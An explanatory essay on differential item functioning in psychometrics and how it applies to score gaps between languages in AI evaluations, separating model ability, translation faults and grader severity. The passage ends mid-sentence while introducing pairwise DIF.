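# Differential item functioning and the sources of cross-language score gaps in AI evaluation

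## What can a score gap between two languages come from?

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability, but from different groups, have different chances of getting it right. Psychometricians, who study how tests measure abilities and attitudes, have looked for DIF for decades in school tests that pupils in many countries take in their own languages. People who evaluate AI models now have a similar problem. When they give a model the same questions in several languages, its scores differ, and they often don't know why.

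Suppose a model answers a set of questions in English and in Swahili, and a second AI model marks each answer as a pass or a fail. In English 80% of the answers pass, and in Swahili 70% do. The model may well be worse in Swahili, but the ten-point gap could also come from the translation of the questions or from the marking, since the second model may not apply the same standard in both languages. Chung and Freienthal (2026) make a similar point in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, that evaluations across languages typically mix real differences in performance with unstable measurement. Measurement problems can be divided further into problems with the questions and problems with the marking, which need different fixes. A translator can correct a bad translation, but uneven marking requires a different grader or a correction to the current grader's scores.

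### The model, the question and the grader

An item is one test question or task, and all its language versions count as the same item. A grader is the person, simple program or AI model that turns an answer into a score. AI graders come in two forms. General-purpose language models follow written instructions to rate an answer, for instance from 1 to 5, while reward models are models that developers train to output a number for quality. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Exact-match scoring is a cruder method in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with a stored key. This works for arithmetic and multiple choice but not for essays.

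A score gap can come from the model under test, which is the source most readers of a league table have in mind. If the model reasons less well in Swahili, it will get more answers wrong even when the translation and marking are perfect. Sometimes the problem arises before any reasoning. Government AI institutes jointly ran safety tests in ten languages, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports more invented or meaningless responses in languages with less training text, such as Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

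Translation can change an item without anyone noticing. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated from English into ten other languages. One English problem prices glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. In the German version, every glass after the first gets the discount. Four glasses would cost $16 under the English wording and $14 under the German, so a model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong. Not every translation error lowers scores. Another German question had Thursday where the English had Tuesday, but most models inferred the intended day.

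An item's right answer can change even when the translation is faithful. Vij and colleagues describe a prompt about T. S. Eliot's works that was meant to test whether models would help with copyright violations. Canadian annotators, who assessed the Cantonese responses for readers in Canada, noted that Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything illegal.

Graders differ in severity, meaning how strictly they mark answers of equal quality, and one grader's severity can vary by language. This can happen even when the grader is a program that makes no judgements. The exact-match program that Peter and colleagues started from, a common one from the data-science website Kaggle, treats a dot as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it turns "2.000", which is two thousand in French-style notation, into 2. It also marked many correct Bengali answers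 wrong because models often wrote them in Bengali numerals.

Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the program separately, so their results show how differently the sources of a gap can combine. The table gives the gap to English, in percentage points, for three models from 2025.

| Model and language | Original questions and program | New program only | Corrected questions only | Both corrected |
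|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 56.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 18.4 |

GPT-5's French gap came almost entirely from the test itself. Gemma's very large Bengali gap came mostly from the scoring program's handling of numerals. Correcting only the questions widened that gap slightly, because Gemma's English score improved while the program kept marking correct Bengali answers wrong. Most of GPT OSS 20B's Swahili gap remained after the corrections. GPT-5 scored 98.4% on the same corrected Swahili questions, so they were answerable, and the most likely cause of the remaining gap is the smaller model itself. Some doubt remains because Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations mainly among the questions that most strong models failed. A weaker model could still answer wrongly because of an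 awkward sentence that strong models understand.

A gap can also come from memorized questions, a cause that doesn't fit neatly under either the model or the item. The English originals of these problems have been public for years, and Peter and colleagues think some models were probably trained on them. A model that has memorized an English question but was never trained on the Swahili version has an advantage in English that comes from neither better reasoning nor a translation error.

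Errors can also make a gap look too small. In the earlier example, a model scored 80% in English and 70% in Swahili. Suppose a careful bilingual reader would pass 80% of its English answers but only 60% of its Swahili ones. The AI grader marks English well but accepts a quarter of the poor Swahili answers. Poor answers are 40% of the Swahili total, so this error adds 10 points and raises the pass rate from 60% to 70%. The reported gap is ten points when it should be twenty. If the grader accepted half of the poor answers, both languages would score 80% and the results would show no gap. Zhou and colleagues found that AI graders tended to score the same content more generously in languages with less text online. A translation can also hide a gap if its wording happens to give away part of the solution.

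Random grading errors can distort the comparison even if the grader is neither strict nor lenient. Suppose that 80% of the answers are good in both English and Swahili, but the grader reverses one Swahili verdict in six at random. It then passes five sixths of the good Swahili answers and one sixth of the bad ones, or 70% in total, so its random errors produce the whole gap. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about such errors. It tested AI graders in 15 languages on picking the better of two answers, and they did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. To divide a particular gap among its sources, an evaluator needs more than the two pass rates, for instance human scores for a sample of the same answers.

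### Ability, difficulty and the logit

Saying that a model is "worse in Swahili" assumes an ability that nobody can observe. Wells, in *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, gives the example of an instrument that estimates the perimeter of objects. A researcher can find out whether it overestimates rectangles but not circles by measuring both with a more accurate instrument. Mathematical ability cannot be checked this way because it has to be inferred from answers to test items, and those items may themselves measure it inaccurately.

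The simplest model for that inference carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty, on a common scale, and makes the chance of success depend only on the difference:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds and is measured in logits. If a test-taker has ability 2 and an item has difficulty 1, the log-odds are 2 − 1 = 1. The odds are then e, or about 2.72 to 1, and the chance of success is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the chance is 50%.

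The size of a percentage-point gap in logits depends on where the scores fall on the scale. A drop from 80% to 70% is about 0.54 logits, while a drop from 98% to 88% is about 1.9. Near the top of the scale, a small percentage gap can therefore reflect a large difference in ability.

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply, and it makes no allowance for lucky guesses; richer models add a parameter per item to account for each of these. But the Rasch model is enough to show the central difficulty, which is that different causes can produce the same score gap. If all items are equally hard, a score of 80% in English corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, and 70% in Swahili to 0.85. The formula gives 70% if the model's ability is 0.54 logits lower in Swahili, and also if its ability is the same but the Swahili questions are 0.54 logits harder.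 A stricter grader in Swahili could produce the same score.

Researchers often assume where a gap comes from. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what language models know about different cultures, uses a Rasch model in which each item has the same difficulty in all languages, while each AI model has a separate ability in each language. Any gap therefore counts as a difference in ability. If the test included the German glasses problem, the translator's mistake would be counted as lower ability in the AI model. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, instead used the answers of about a hundred AI models to estimate difficulties separately for each language, which allows for questions that become harder in translation. But the separate scales can't be compared without a common reference, usually a set of items presumed to work alike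 in every language.

### DIF, impact and bias

A test should have measurement invariance if its scores are to be compared across groups. For a single item, Wells defines this as test-takers of equal ability having the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to. An item that breaks this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF). Wells gives the example of a mathematics question on which Korean students do better than American students of equal ability.

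Impact, in Wells's usage, is a difference in ability between the groups. It is easy to confuse with DIF because both can produce the same raw scores. Suppose that one group has ability 1, another has ability 0, and an item has difficulty 0 for both. The groups succeed 73% and 50% of the time, and the 23-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability. If both groups instead have ability 1, but the item has difficulty 0 in the first group's language and 1 in the second's, the success rates are again 73% and 50%, and the whole gap is DIF. Dorans and Holland's remedy, in *DIF Detection and Description* (1992), a report from the American testing organisation ETS, is to "compare the comparable" by matching test-takers on ability before examining the item.

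Definitions of "impact" vary. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* uses the word for any observed difference between groups, whatever the cause. Wells's narrower sense is more useful for tracing a gap to its sources because it refers to one of those sources.

Saying that an item is biased is a stronger claim than saying that it shows DIF. The same chapter defines bias as a systematic difference between two quantities that should be equal, and whether they should be equal depends on the purpose of the test. True differences in the ability that a test is meant to measure are not bias, but differences caused by an unintended skill or by the testing conditions are. DIF is therefore a reason to examine an item, but it does not by itself show that the item is biased. Wells notes that a group of items may be relatively hard in one region because students there had less opportunity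 to learn the material. If the test is supposed to cover that material, the DIF is informative and the items may be fair, but this reasoning does not justify the DIF in the German glasses problem.

DIF also does not show where in the process the fault lies. If a grader wrongly fails good Swahili answers to one question, that item becomes harder in Swahili, just as it would if the question were mistranslated. Someone has to read the question and the answers to tell which happened.

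### School tests, and where the comparison breaks down

PISA and TIMSS are the best-known tests to have faced this problem with people. The OECD runs PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) runs TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, which tests pupils in the fourth and eighth grades. Both are what Braun and Kirsch (2025), in *Large-Scale Assessments in International Contexts*, call international large-scale assessments, surveys that assess the knowledge and skills of whole populations to compare them.

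Comparing Finland with Japan, for example, requires a Finnish and a Japanese version of each item, and graders in each country who read the written answers in their own language. If Finland scores lower, its pupils may know less, the Finnish versions of the questions may be harder, or its graders may be stricter. The gap in the English and Swahili case has the same possible causes.

In PISA, the language groups consist of different people, and a pupil's language is tied to a country, a curriculum and a school system. In an AI evaluation, however, one model can take every language version, so an evaluator can change the language and keep everything else the same. A pupil who took several versions would remember the earlier ones, but a model that starts each version in a fresh session retains nothing from the previous one.

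A model that takes the same test in two languages may not have the same ability in both, so comparing it with itself does not guarantee a match on ability. Dhar and colleagues point out that their "groups" are language versions taken by the same AI models, and that matching on ability is then ill-defined because the language itself affects how well the models perform. An item-by-item comparison shows how much a model's score on each question drops in Swahili, but that drop still combines the effects of ability, translation and grading. A DIF analysis needs a match on ability in Swahili, which has to be estimated from Swahili items that may themselves be faulty.

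## How does a differential item functioning analysis find an item that works differently in one language?

School testing agencies cannot observe ability, so they match test-takers on a substitute, usually the total test score. For each item, a DIF analysis compares how often people with similar scores succeed in each language. If the rates are equal, the item shows no DIF, even if the groups' average scores are far apart. Zieky (2003) acknowledges in *A DIF Primer* that people with equal scores may not be identical, but considers them reasonably closely matched on whatever the test measures.

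A gap between two language groups on an item can disappear when test takers are matched by total score. Suppose that 300 people take a test in English and 300 others take it in a second language, and that analysts sort them into three bands by total score. In both groups, 40% of the low band, 60% of the middle band and 80% of the high band get a particular item right. The English group has 50 people in the low band, 100 in the middle and 150 in the high band, while the other group has 150, 100 and 50. Overall, 67% of the English group and 53% of the other group get the item right. Because the success rates are the same within each band, the item has no DIF, and the 13-point gap is entirely impact.

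Now suppose that both groups have 100 people in every band, and that an item has these results:

| Band | English: right | English: wrong | Other language: right | Other language: wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 25 | 75 | 2.00 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 1.83 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 68 | 32 | 1.88 |

The overall success rates are 60% and 46%, so the raw gap is about as large as before. This time the groups have the same spread of ability, and the gap remains within every ability band.

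### The Mantel–Haenszel method

Mantel and Haenszel published their method in 1959 for retrospective studies of disease, and psychometricians later adopted it for test items. It condenses the comparisons in all the bands into one number. Let A and B be the numbers of right and wrong answers in English in one band, C and D the same numbers in the other language, and T the total of all four. The odds ratio in that band is (A × D) / (B × C), which is the odds of success in English divided by the odds in the other language. The common odds ratio, α, pools the bands:

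α = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T)

Σ means the sum over the bands. In the example, the numerator is 15 + 16.5 + 12.8 = 44.3 and the denominator is 7.5 + 9 + 6.8 = 23.3, so α is about 1.90. With no DIF, α would be 1. Here, among people with similar total scores, the odds of success are almost twice as high in English.

ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale of item difficulty, called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(α)

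Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the result for the example is about −1.51. A negative value means that the item is harder for the focal group, which is the group that psychometricians suspect is at a disadvantage. The reference group is the other group, here the people who took the test in English.

With only 300 people per language, some of that difference could be luck. The standard error measures the uncertainty:

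standard error = 2.35 × √( Σ[(AD + αBC) × (A + D + α(B + C)) / T²] / (2 × [Σ(AD / T)]²) )

In the example, this is about 0.42, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.3 to −0.7. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it includes values with a magnitude below 1.

A related significance test counts right answers. Svetina Valdivia, Huang and Botter (2024), in *Detecting differential item functioning in presence of multilevel data*, give the formula, which compares the reference group's right answers with the number to expect if language made no difference within the bands:

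χ² = (|ΣA − ΣE(A)| − 0.5)² / ΣVar(A)

E(A) is the expected number in a band and Var(A) is its variance. In the low band, 65 of the 200 people succeed, so the expected number for English is half of that, 32.5. Over the three bands, the expected total is 159 and the actual total is 180. The variances add up to about 33.2, so χ² is about 12.7, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

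Odds ratios are hard to picture, but ETS has a second statistic, which Dorans and Holland call standardization, for describing DIF after the Mantel–Haenszel method has detected it. It takes the difference in success rates within each band and averages these differences, weighting each band by its share of the focal group. In the example, the differences are −15, −15 and −12 percentage points, and their weighted average is −14. On a 40-item test, a 14-point drop on one item lowers the average score by only 0.35 percentage points. Several such items matter more if they all favour the same language, but as the textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* notes, items with DIF in opposite directions can cancel each other out.

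Standardization also works for answers with more than two possible scores, such as essays graded from 1 to 5. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, a study of American school tests, Maeda and Lu (2025) divide the weighted difference in average scores by the standard deviation of the item's scores. They treat a result of 0.17 or more in either direction as intermediate DIF and 0.25 or more as large, if it differs significantly from zero. If matched test-takers average 3.8 in English and 3.6 in the other language, and the standard deviation is 1, the result is −0.20, which is in the intermediate range.

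### The ETS categories

ETS sorts right-or-wrong items into three categories, which depend on both the size of the delta value and its statistical significance.

| Category | Condition, ignoring the minus sign |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Delta below 1, or not significantly different from zero |
| B, slight to moderate | Everything between A and C |
| C, moderate to large | Delta of at least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 |

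The item in the example is in category B. Its delta of −1.51 is just large enough for category C, but it is only about 1.2 standard errors (0.51) beyond −1, which is not significant. The category also depends on sample size, so with 300 people per language in each band and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to 0.24 and the same item would be in category C.

A delta of 1 is about 0.43 logits and lowers a 50% chance of success to about 40%. A delta of 1.5 is about 0.64 logits and lowers it to about 35%. According to Zieky, ETS test assemblers choose category A items first and use category B when they run short. They may use a category C item only if the test plan requires it and they judge that the cause is not bias. They must also document the reason and have a second reviewer agree. When ETS computes DIF after people have taken the test, reviewers who had no part in writing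 the test examine every category C item, and ETS removes any that may be unfair before it reports scores.

The category C rule is cautious. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that it often detects few of the items it should, even in large samples. One reason is that if an item's true delta is exactly −1.5, random error puts the estimate closer to zero than the threshold about half the time, whatever the sample size. An evaluator who reviews only category C items will overlook many real translation problems, so it makes sense to review category B items too when there are few enough of them.

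### Logistic regression and DIF that changes with ability

In the example, the disadvantage is nearly the same in every band, between 0.61 and 0.69 logits. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the size of the disadvantage depends on ability, and it can even change direction. For instance, the low, middle and high bands might succeed on an item 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in English but 45%, 50% and 55% of the time in the other language. This could happen if the translation contained both a clue that helps weaker test-takers and an ambiguity that misleads stronger ones. With 100 people per language in each band, the Mantel–Haenszel method would miss this DIF, giving a common odds ratio of exactly 1 and a delta of 0, because the advantage in the low band cancels the disadvantage in the high band.

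Logistic regression can detect it. The method, which Swaminathan and Rogers introduced for DIF in 1990, predicts the log-odds of success on the item from the total score and the language:

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

The variable "group" is 0 for English and 1 for the other language. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, people with the same score have the same chance of answering correctly in either language, and the item has no DIF. If β₂ is nonzero and β₃ is zero, the log-odds of a correct answer differ between the languages by the same amount at every score, which is uniform DIF. If β₃ is nonzero, the effect of language depends on the score, which is non-uniform DIF. For the item that is harder in the other language at every score, β₂ would be about −0.64 and β₃ close to zero. For the item that favors the other language at low scores and English at high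 scores, with the bands coded −1, 0 and 1, β₁ is 0.85, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is −0.65.

*Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression* (Paek, 2009) describes the tests as comparisons between models. Analysts fit the equation with the score alone, then add the group term, then add the product term, and check whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would. To do this, they double the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, and compare the result with a chi-square threshold. For the item that changes sides, the doubled gain is 0 for the group term and about 9.6 for the product term. The threshold for one added term is 3.84, so the non-uniform DIF is significant.

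An analyst can also add both terms at once, which tests for either kind of DIF. The threshold then rises to 5.99, so a weaker effect could be significant when one term is tested alone but not when both are tested together. Paek compared these approaches by simulating a 41-item test with 100 to 500 people per group. Tests for one specific kind of DIF consistently did better than the joint test, but the differences were small. Since an evaluator rarely knows beforehand how a bad translation will affect strong and weak test-takers, the joint test is probably the better choice for a first pass.

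*A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993), one of several simulation studies of this weakness, explains that the Mantel-Haenszel method was never designed for effects that vary with ability. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* reports that, across 384 simulated conditions, logistic regression and a third procedure, the simultaneous item bias test, were equally powerful at detecting these effects. An analyst can also keep the Mantel-Haenszel method and add a check. Penfield's *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity* (2003) tests whether the odds ratio rises or falls steadily from band to band. In the example where the advantage changes sides, it rises from 0.52 to 1.91. Flagging an item when either the Mantel-Haenszel test or the trend test was significant worked well in Penfield's simulations, with few false alarms.

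### Comparing Rasch difficulties

A third method starts from the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. Subtracting the log-odds of two equally able people who take the item in different languages gives

(ability − difficulty in English) − (ability − difficulty in the other language) = difficulty in the other language − difficulty in English

Ability cancels out in the Rasch comparison, so an item's DIF is the difference between its difficulties in the two languages. An analyst can fit the model separately to each language group, use anchor items to put the two sets of difficulties on a common scale, and then subtract. If the model holds, the logarithm of the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, 0.64 logits in the first example, estimates the same difference. However, the Rasch comparison assumes that the item separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply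 in both languages. An item that favors one language group at low ability and the other at high ability breaks this assumption, and a single difference in difficulty cannot describe it.

The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

t = (d₁ − d₂) / √(se₁² + se₂²)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the item's difficulties in the two groups, and se₁ and se₂ are their standard errors. If the difference is 0.64 logits and each standard error is 0.12, t is about 3.8. In large samples, values beyond 1.96 are significant.

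Analysts also need to know whether a statistically significant difference is large enough to matter. Draba (1977), in *The Identification and Interpretation of Item Bias*, proposed half a logit as the point where a shift becomes conspicuous, because difficulties on a typical test run from about −2.5 to 2.5 logits and half a logit is a tenth of that range. This threshold is a convention, not a finding about fairness, though it is close to the 0.43 logits at which ETS category B begins.

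In large samples, a DIF analysis needs a threshold for the size of the shift. Tristán (2006), in *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis*, looked for gender DIF on a 21-item test that 21,820 people had taken. In the full sample, 20 of the 21 items showed significant DIF, but only 5 did in a subsample of 250 women and 250 men, because the larger sample made even tiny differences significant. Tristán recalculates the standard errors as if every sample had 100 people, which brings the two analyses closer together but discards most of the precision that a large sample provides. Reporting the size of the shift with its ordinary standard error keeps that precision and lets readers apply whatever threshold suits their purpose.

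### When the matching score is faulty

All of these methods compare people of supposedly equal ability, and faulty items can distort the match. Suppose a 40-item test has eight mistranslated items, each of which lowers the chance of success in the other language by 25 percentage points. Someone who would score 24 in English then scores 22 on average in the other language. Matching by total score pairs that person with a weaker test-taker who scored 22 in English. As a result, the 32 sound items look easier in the other language than they are, and the mistranslated ones look less faulty.

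ETS tries to prevent this with a two-step procedure, often called purification. Analysts first run a preliminary DIF analysis and remove items with high DIF values from the matching score. They then match people again on the remaining items and recalculate DIF for every item, including the removed ones. This only partly answers the objection that searching for biased items with a score that includes them is circular, because the preliminary analysis still uses the faulty score.

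Zwick found that purification improves detection when most of the faulty items favour the same group, but can reduce it when the DIF is balanced between the groups. In a balanced test, the errors roughly cancel out in the total score, so the score is already a fair basis for matching, and removing items shortens the test and may unbalance it. *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures* (Zwick, Ye and Isham, 2013), a later simulation study, also rejects the common assumption that purification always gives more accurate results. Zwick still recommends purification when the likely direction of the DIF is unknown. Mistranslations probably make items harder more often than easier, so the case for purification is fairly strong for translated tests.

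Three bands keep an example short, but they are too coarse for real use. If the middle band covers scores from 15 to 25, the English group may average 21 within it and the other group 19, and part of this difference in ability will look like DIF. In *DIF detection with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure*, Socha, DeMars and colleagues (2015) compared such broad bands with "thin" matching, which uses narrow ones. They recommend thin matching together with purification whenever feasible. Thin matching needs more people, because a score level with test-takers from only one language contributes nothing to the comparison.

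Even a score without faulty items measures ability imperfectly. This seems to be a minor problem on long tests with many test-takers. *An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF* (1995) compares matching on observed scores with matching on true ability, which is possible in a calculation but not in practice. Both methods gave similar odds ratios, even when one group was considerably more able than the other. On a test with only a few items, the total score measures ability much less precisely, so there is less reason to trust the match.

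### Why a flag is not a diagnosis

A flagged item may have nothing wrong with it. If an analyst tests 40 sound items at a 5% significance level, about two false alarms should be expected. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, points out that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags could be false alarms. Stricter thresholds would remove some of these but miss more items with real DIF. Missed items are already common in small samples. Svetina Valdivia and colleagues compared four detection methods by simulation, and all of them had little power to detect slight DIF when the groups were small.

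Real DIF can also come from a skill that the test covers only briefly. Zieky imagines a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people on the total score mostly matches them on algebra. If one group is better at geometry than its algebra scores would suggest, the geometry questions will show DIF even though they are fair. If the groups were two countries with different curricula, a bilingual reviewer who checked those questions for translation errors would find none.

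The same question can be fair in one test and unfair in another. Zieky's example is a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men of equal overall knowledge do. It is fair in a licensing test for nurses if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might not be in a test of general knowledge. ETS has found that questions on military subjects tend to be harder for women than for matched men. It keeps such questions out of general skills tests, but an American history test still has to include questions about wars.

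Maeda and Lu looked for such patterns on a much larger scale. They analysed 42,180 items from English language arts and mathematics tests for grades 3 to 11 that pupils in 20 US states and territories took between 2013 and 2023. For eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, they calculated each item's DIF after sorting pupils into ten ability levels. They then trained a language model, DeBERTa-v3-large, to predict from an item's text how likely it was to favour either group. They held out about a tenth of the items to test the predictions, and used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction.

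The table shows how well the predictions worked. R² is the share of the item-to-item variation in DIF that they account for. The other two columns are in delta units or their equivalent.

| Groups compared | R² | Standard deviation of DIF | Average standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | .32 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Asian and White pupils | .20 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Hispanic and White pupils | .16 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
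| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | .12 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Black and White pupils | .11 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Pupils with and without disabilities | .11 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| English learners and other pupils | .08 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Native American and White pupils | .04 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The lowest figure, for Native American pupils, is weak evidence about the items. Each item had only 166 of these pupils on average, and the standard error was larger than the whole spread of DIF values, so there was little but noise to predict. The result for English learners is more informative. Their DIF varied more than any other group's and far more than the standard error, yet the text predicted only 8% of the variation. Maeda and Lu had to leave out the reading passages for 37% of the items, and the model's input included no pictures or graphs, so some of the causes may lie in this missing material.

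Many of the words that SHAP picked out were ordinary school vocabulary. "Narrator", "summarize" and "inference" were associated with items that favoured girls, and "growth", "decay" and "rounded" with items that favoured boys. Maeda and Lu conclude that many such words mark minor subject areas that the test was designed to cover, like geometry in Zieky's example. Girls may write better than boys with the same overall score, and writing items would then show DIF because the test has fewer of them. This could also explain why reviewers of flagged items so often disagree about what is wrong.

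That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The explanation rests on a reading of the word lists, which also include words with no obvious meaning for DIF, such as "a" and "two". Maeda and Lu also stress that the associations are correlations, so removing the phrase "read the following story" from an item may not change its DIF if one group is better at reading stories. The items had also passed a fairness review before any pupil saw them, which had probably removed the most obvious sources of bias. Hastily translated questions could contain a much larger share of real faults.

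The study compared groups of pupils, not language versions of the items, so it offers no direct evidence about translation. Its comparison of English learners with other pupils still shows how hard it can be to interpret a flag. "Sentence" and "meaning" were among the words associated with items that favoured the other pupils. Understanding sentences is part of the subject on a language arts test. But if a mathematics question showed the same DIF because of a long sentence, it would be measuring English as well as mathematics and would need rewriting.

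## Why can a DIF analysis miss an error that affects a whole language?

A DIF analysis compares each item with the other items on the same test, so a single Swahili question that a translator has made confusing stands out. But if the translator makes every question slightly confusing, or the grader marks every Swahili answer a little too strictly, no item stands out, and the analysis treats the whole drop in scores as lower ability.

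### Three causes in one equation

The Rasch model subtracts an item's difficulty from the test-taker's ability. Two more terms allow for problems with the translation and the marking:

log-odds of credit = ability − difficulty − extra difficulty − severity

Here "credit" means that the grader accepts the answer. Ability is the model's ability in the language of the test, and difficulty is the item's difficulty in English. Extra difficulty is whatever the translation adds to that item, and severity is the grader's strictness in that language. Both are zero in English, so the Swahili values are differences from English. Subtracting the Swahili equation from the English one shows how far an item's log-odds drop:

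drop = loss of ability + extra difficulty + severity

An evaluator can estimate the drop on each item from the scores, but cannot separate it into loss of ability, extra item difficulty and severity. If every item's extra difficulty rises by 1 logit and the loss of ability falls by 1 logit, every drop stays the same, and so does every predicted score. The same is true of offsetting changes between severity and either of the other two.

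Take a test of five equally hard items on which a model earns credit 80% of the time in English. In Swahili, four items become harder by 1.0 logits and the fifth by 1.8, so the success rates fall to 60% and 40%. At least three explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Loss of ability | Extra difficulty, items 1–4 | Extra difficulty, item 5 | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, one bad item | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
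| Five bad items | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Strict grader, one bad item | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In every row the terms add up to 1.0 for the first four items and 1.8 for the fifth, so all three explanations predict the same scores. Mixtures of the three also predict these scores, such as a loss of ability of 0.5, a severity of 0.3, and an extra difficulty of 0.2 for each of the first four items and 1.0 for the fifth.

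The explanations share only the claim that item 5 has become 0.8 logits harder relative to the other four, and this relative change is what a DIF analysis can find. On the ETS scale, the change is a delta of about −1.9, large enough for category C. An evaluator who repairs item 5 and repeats the analysis will find no DIF, but will still have an unexplained drop from 80% to 60%.

Psychometricians have long known about this. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010), a report from the Dutch testing organisation Cito, quotes a 1981 remark by Scheuneman that the average bias across items becomes part of the apparent difference between the groups. A DIF analysis can then detect only how each item's bias differs from that average.

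Collecting more answers does not help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, explain that a change in ability can still offset a change in item difficulty, however large the two groups are. If the test has at least three items, this is the only thing the answers leave undetermined in their model, which has no term for the grader. Adding a term for the grader adds a second undetermined constant. Adding more languages does not help either. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of Large-scale Item Response Data under Measurement Non-invariance*, describe the same problem for the many countries in PISA, where a change in a country's average ability can offset a change in the DIF of its items.

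Testing several AI models can narrow the range of explanations. Suppose one model drops by 1.0 logits from English to Swahili on the four ordinary items, and another drops by only 0.2. If the second model is no more able in Swahili than in English, the translation and the grader together can account for at most 0.2 logits, so at least 0.8 of the first model's drop is a real loss of ability. This assumes that translation problems and grading errors affect both models equally. Either assumption could fail. For example, awkward wording may lower only the weaker model's score.

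An error stays completely hidden only if it lowers the log-odds by about the same amount on every item, and not every grading error does. If a grader wrongly rejects a quarter of all correct Swahili answers, an item with a 90% success rate falls to 67.5%, or by 1.5 logits, while an item with a 50% success rate falls to 37.5%, or by 0.5 logits. The easy items would then show DIF, but an evaluator might well look for translation errors in them even though the grader is at fault.

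### Choosing anchor items

Analysts usually deal with this by assuming that some items, called anchors, work the same way in both languages, and setting their DIF to zero. If items 1 to 4 are the anchors in the example, this rules out the explanation with five bad items but not the one with the strict grader, because the grader marks the anchor items too.

A wrong anchor produces a tidy but false result. With item 5 as the only anchor, the estimated loss of ability becomes 1.8 logits, and the other four items appear 0.8 logits easier in Swahili. Wallin and Huang work through a similar case in their 2026 review, *Differential Item Functioning* (which has the same title as the textbook chapter), and point out that the predicted answers are identical under the right anchor and the wrong one. A test of how well the model fits the data therefore cannot show which anchor is right.

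The choice of anchor can have large consequences. In an invented example, Bechger, Maris and Verstralen give three arithmetic items to pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school. The difference in difficulty between two of the items is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of the third, 365 − 277, relative to those two changes between groups. An analyst could anchor the scale on the first two items, because they are the majority, or on the subtraction, because curriculum experts consider it the only item that both groups should find easy. Both choices fit the data equally well, but for the same pass mark, half of the secondary pupils pass under the first choice and about 10% under the second.

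Choosing anchors from the data is circular because a DIF analysis requires sound items as anchors, and the analyst needs a DIF analysis to find them. Purification has the same problem. As Wallin and Huang explain, the current anchors determine the scale on which the analyst measures DIF, and those measurements determine the next set of anchors. This process may settle on an incorrect set.

A short list of anchors is less likely to include a faulty item, but it links the two scales less precisely than a long list whose items are all sound.

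Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, use real data to show that whether an item is found to have DIF can depend on which other items are analysed with it. They analysed the answers of 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers to six items, comparing those who came from vocational education with those who came straight from secondary school. Three standard methods agreed that items 14, 16, 22 and 24 had DIF and that items 3 and 20 did not. After Bechger and Maris removed items 14 and 16, the same three methods agreed that item 3 had DIF and that items 22 and 24 did not, even though the answers to those items had not changed.

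### DIF as a property of pairs

Bechger and Maris conclude that the search for individual DIF items is a mistake. An item's difficulty has no fixed value, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, but the difference in difficulty between two items does. They therefore define DIF for pairs of items:

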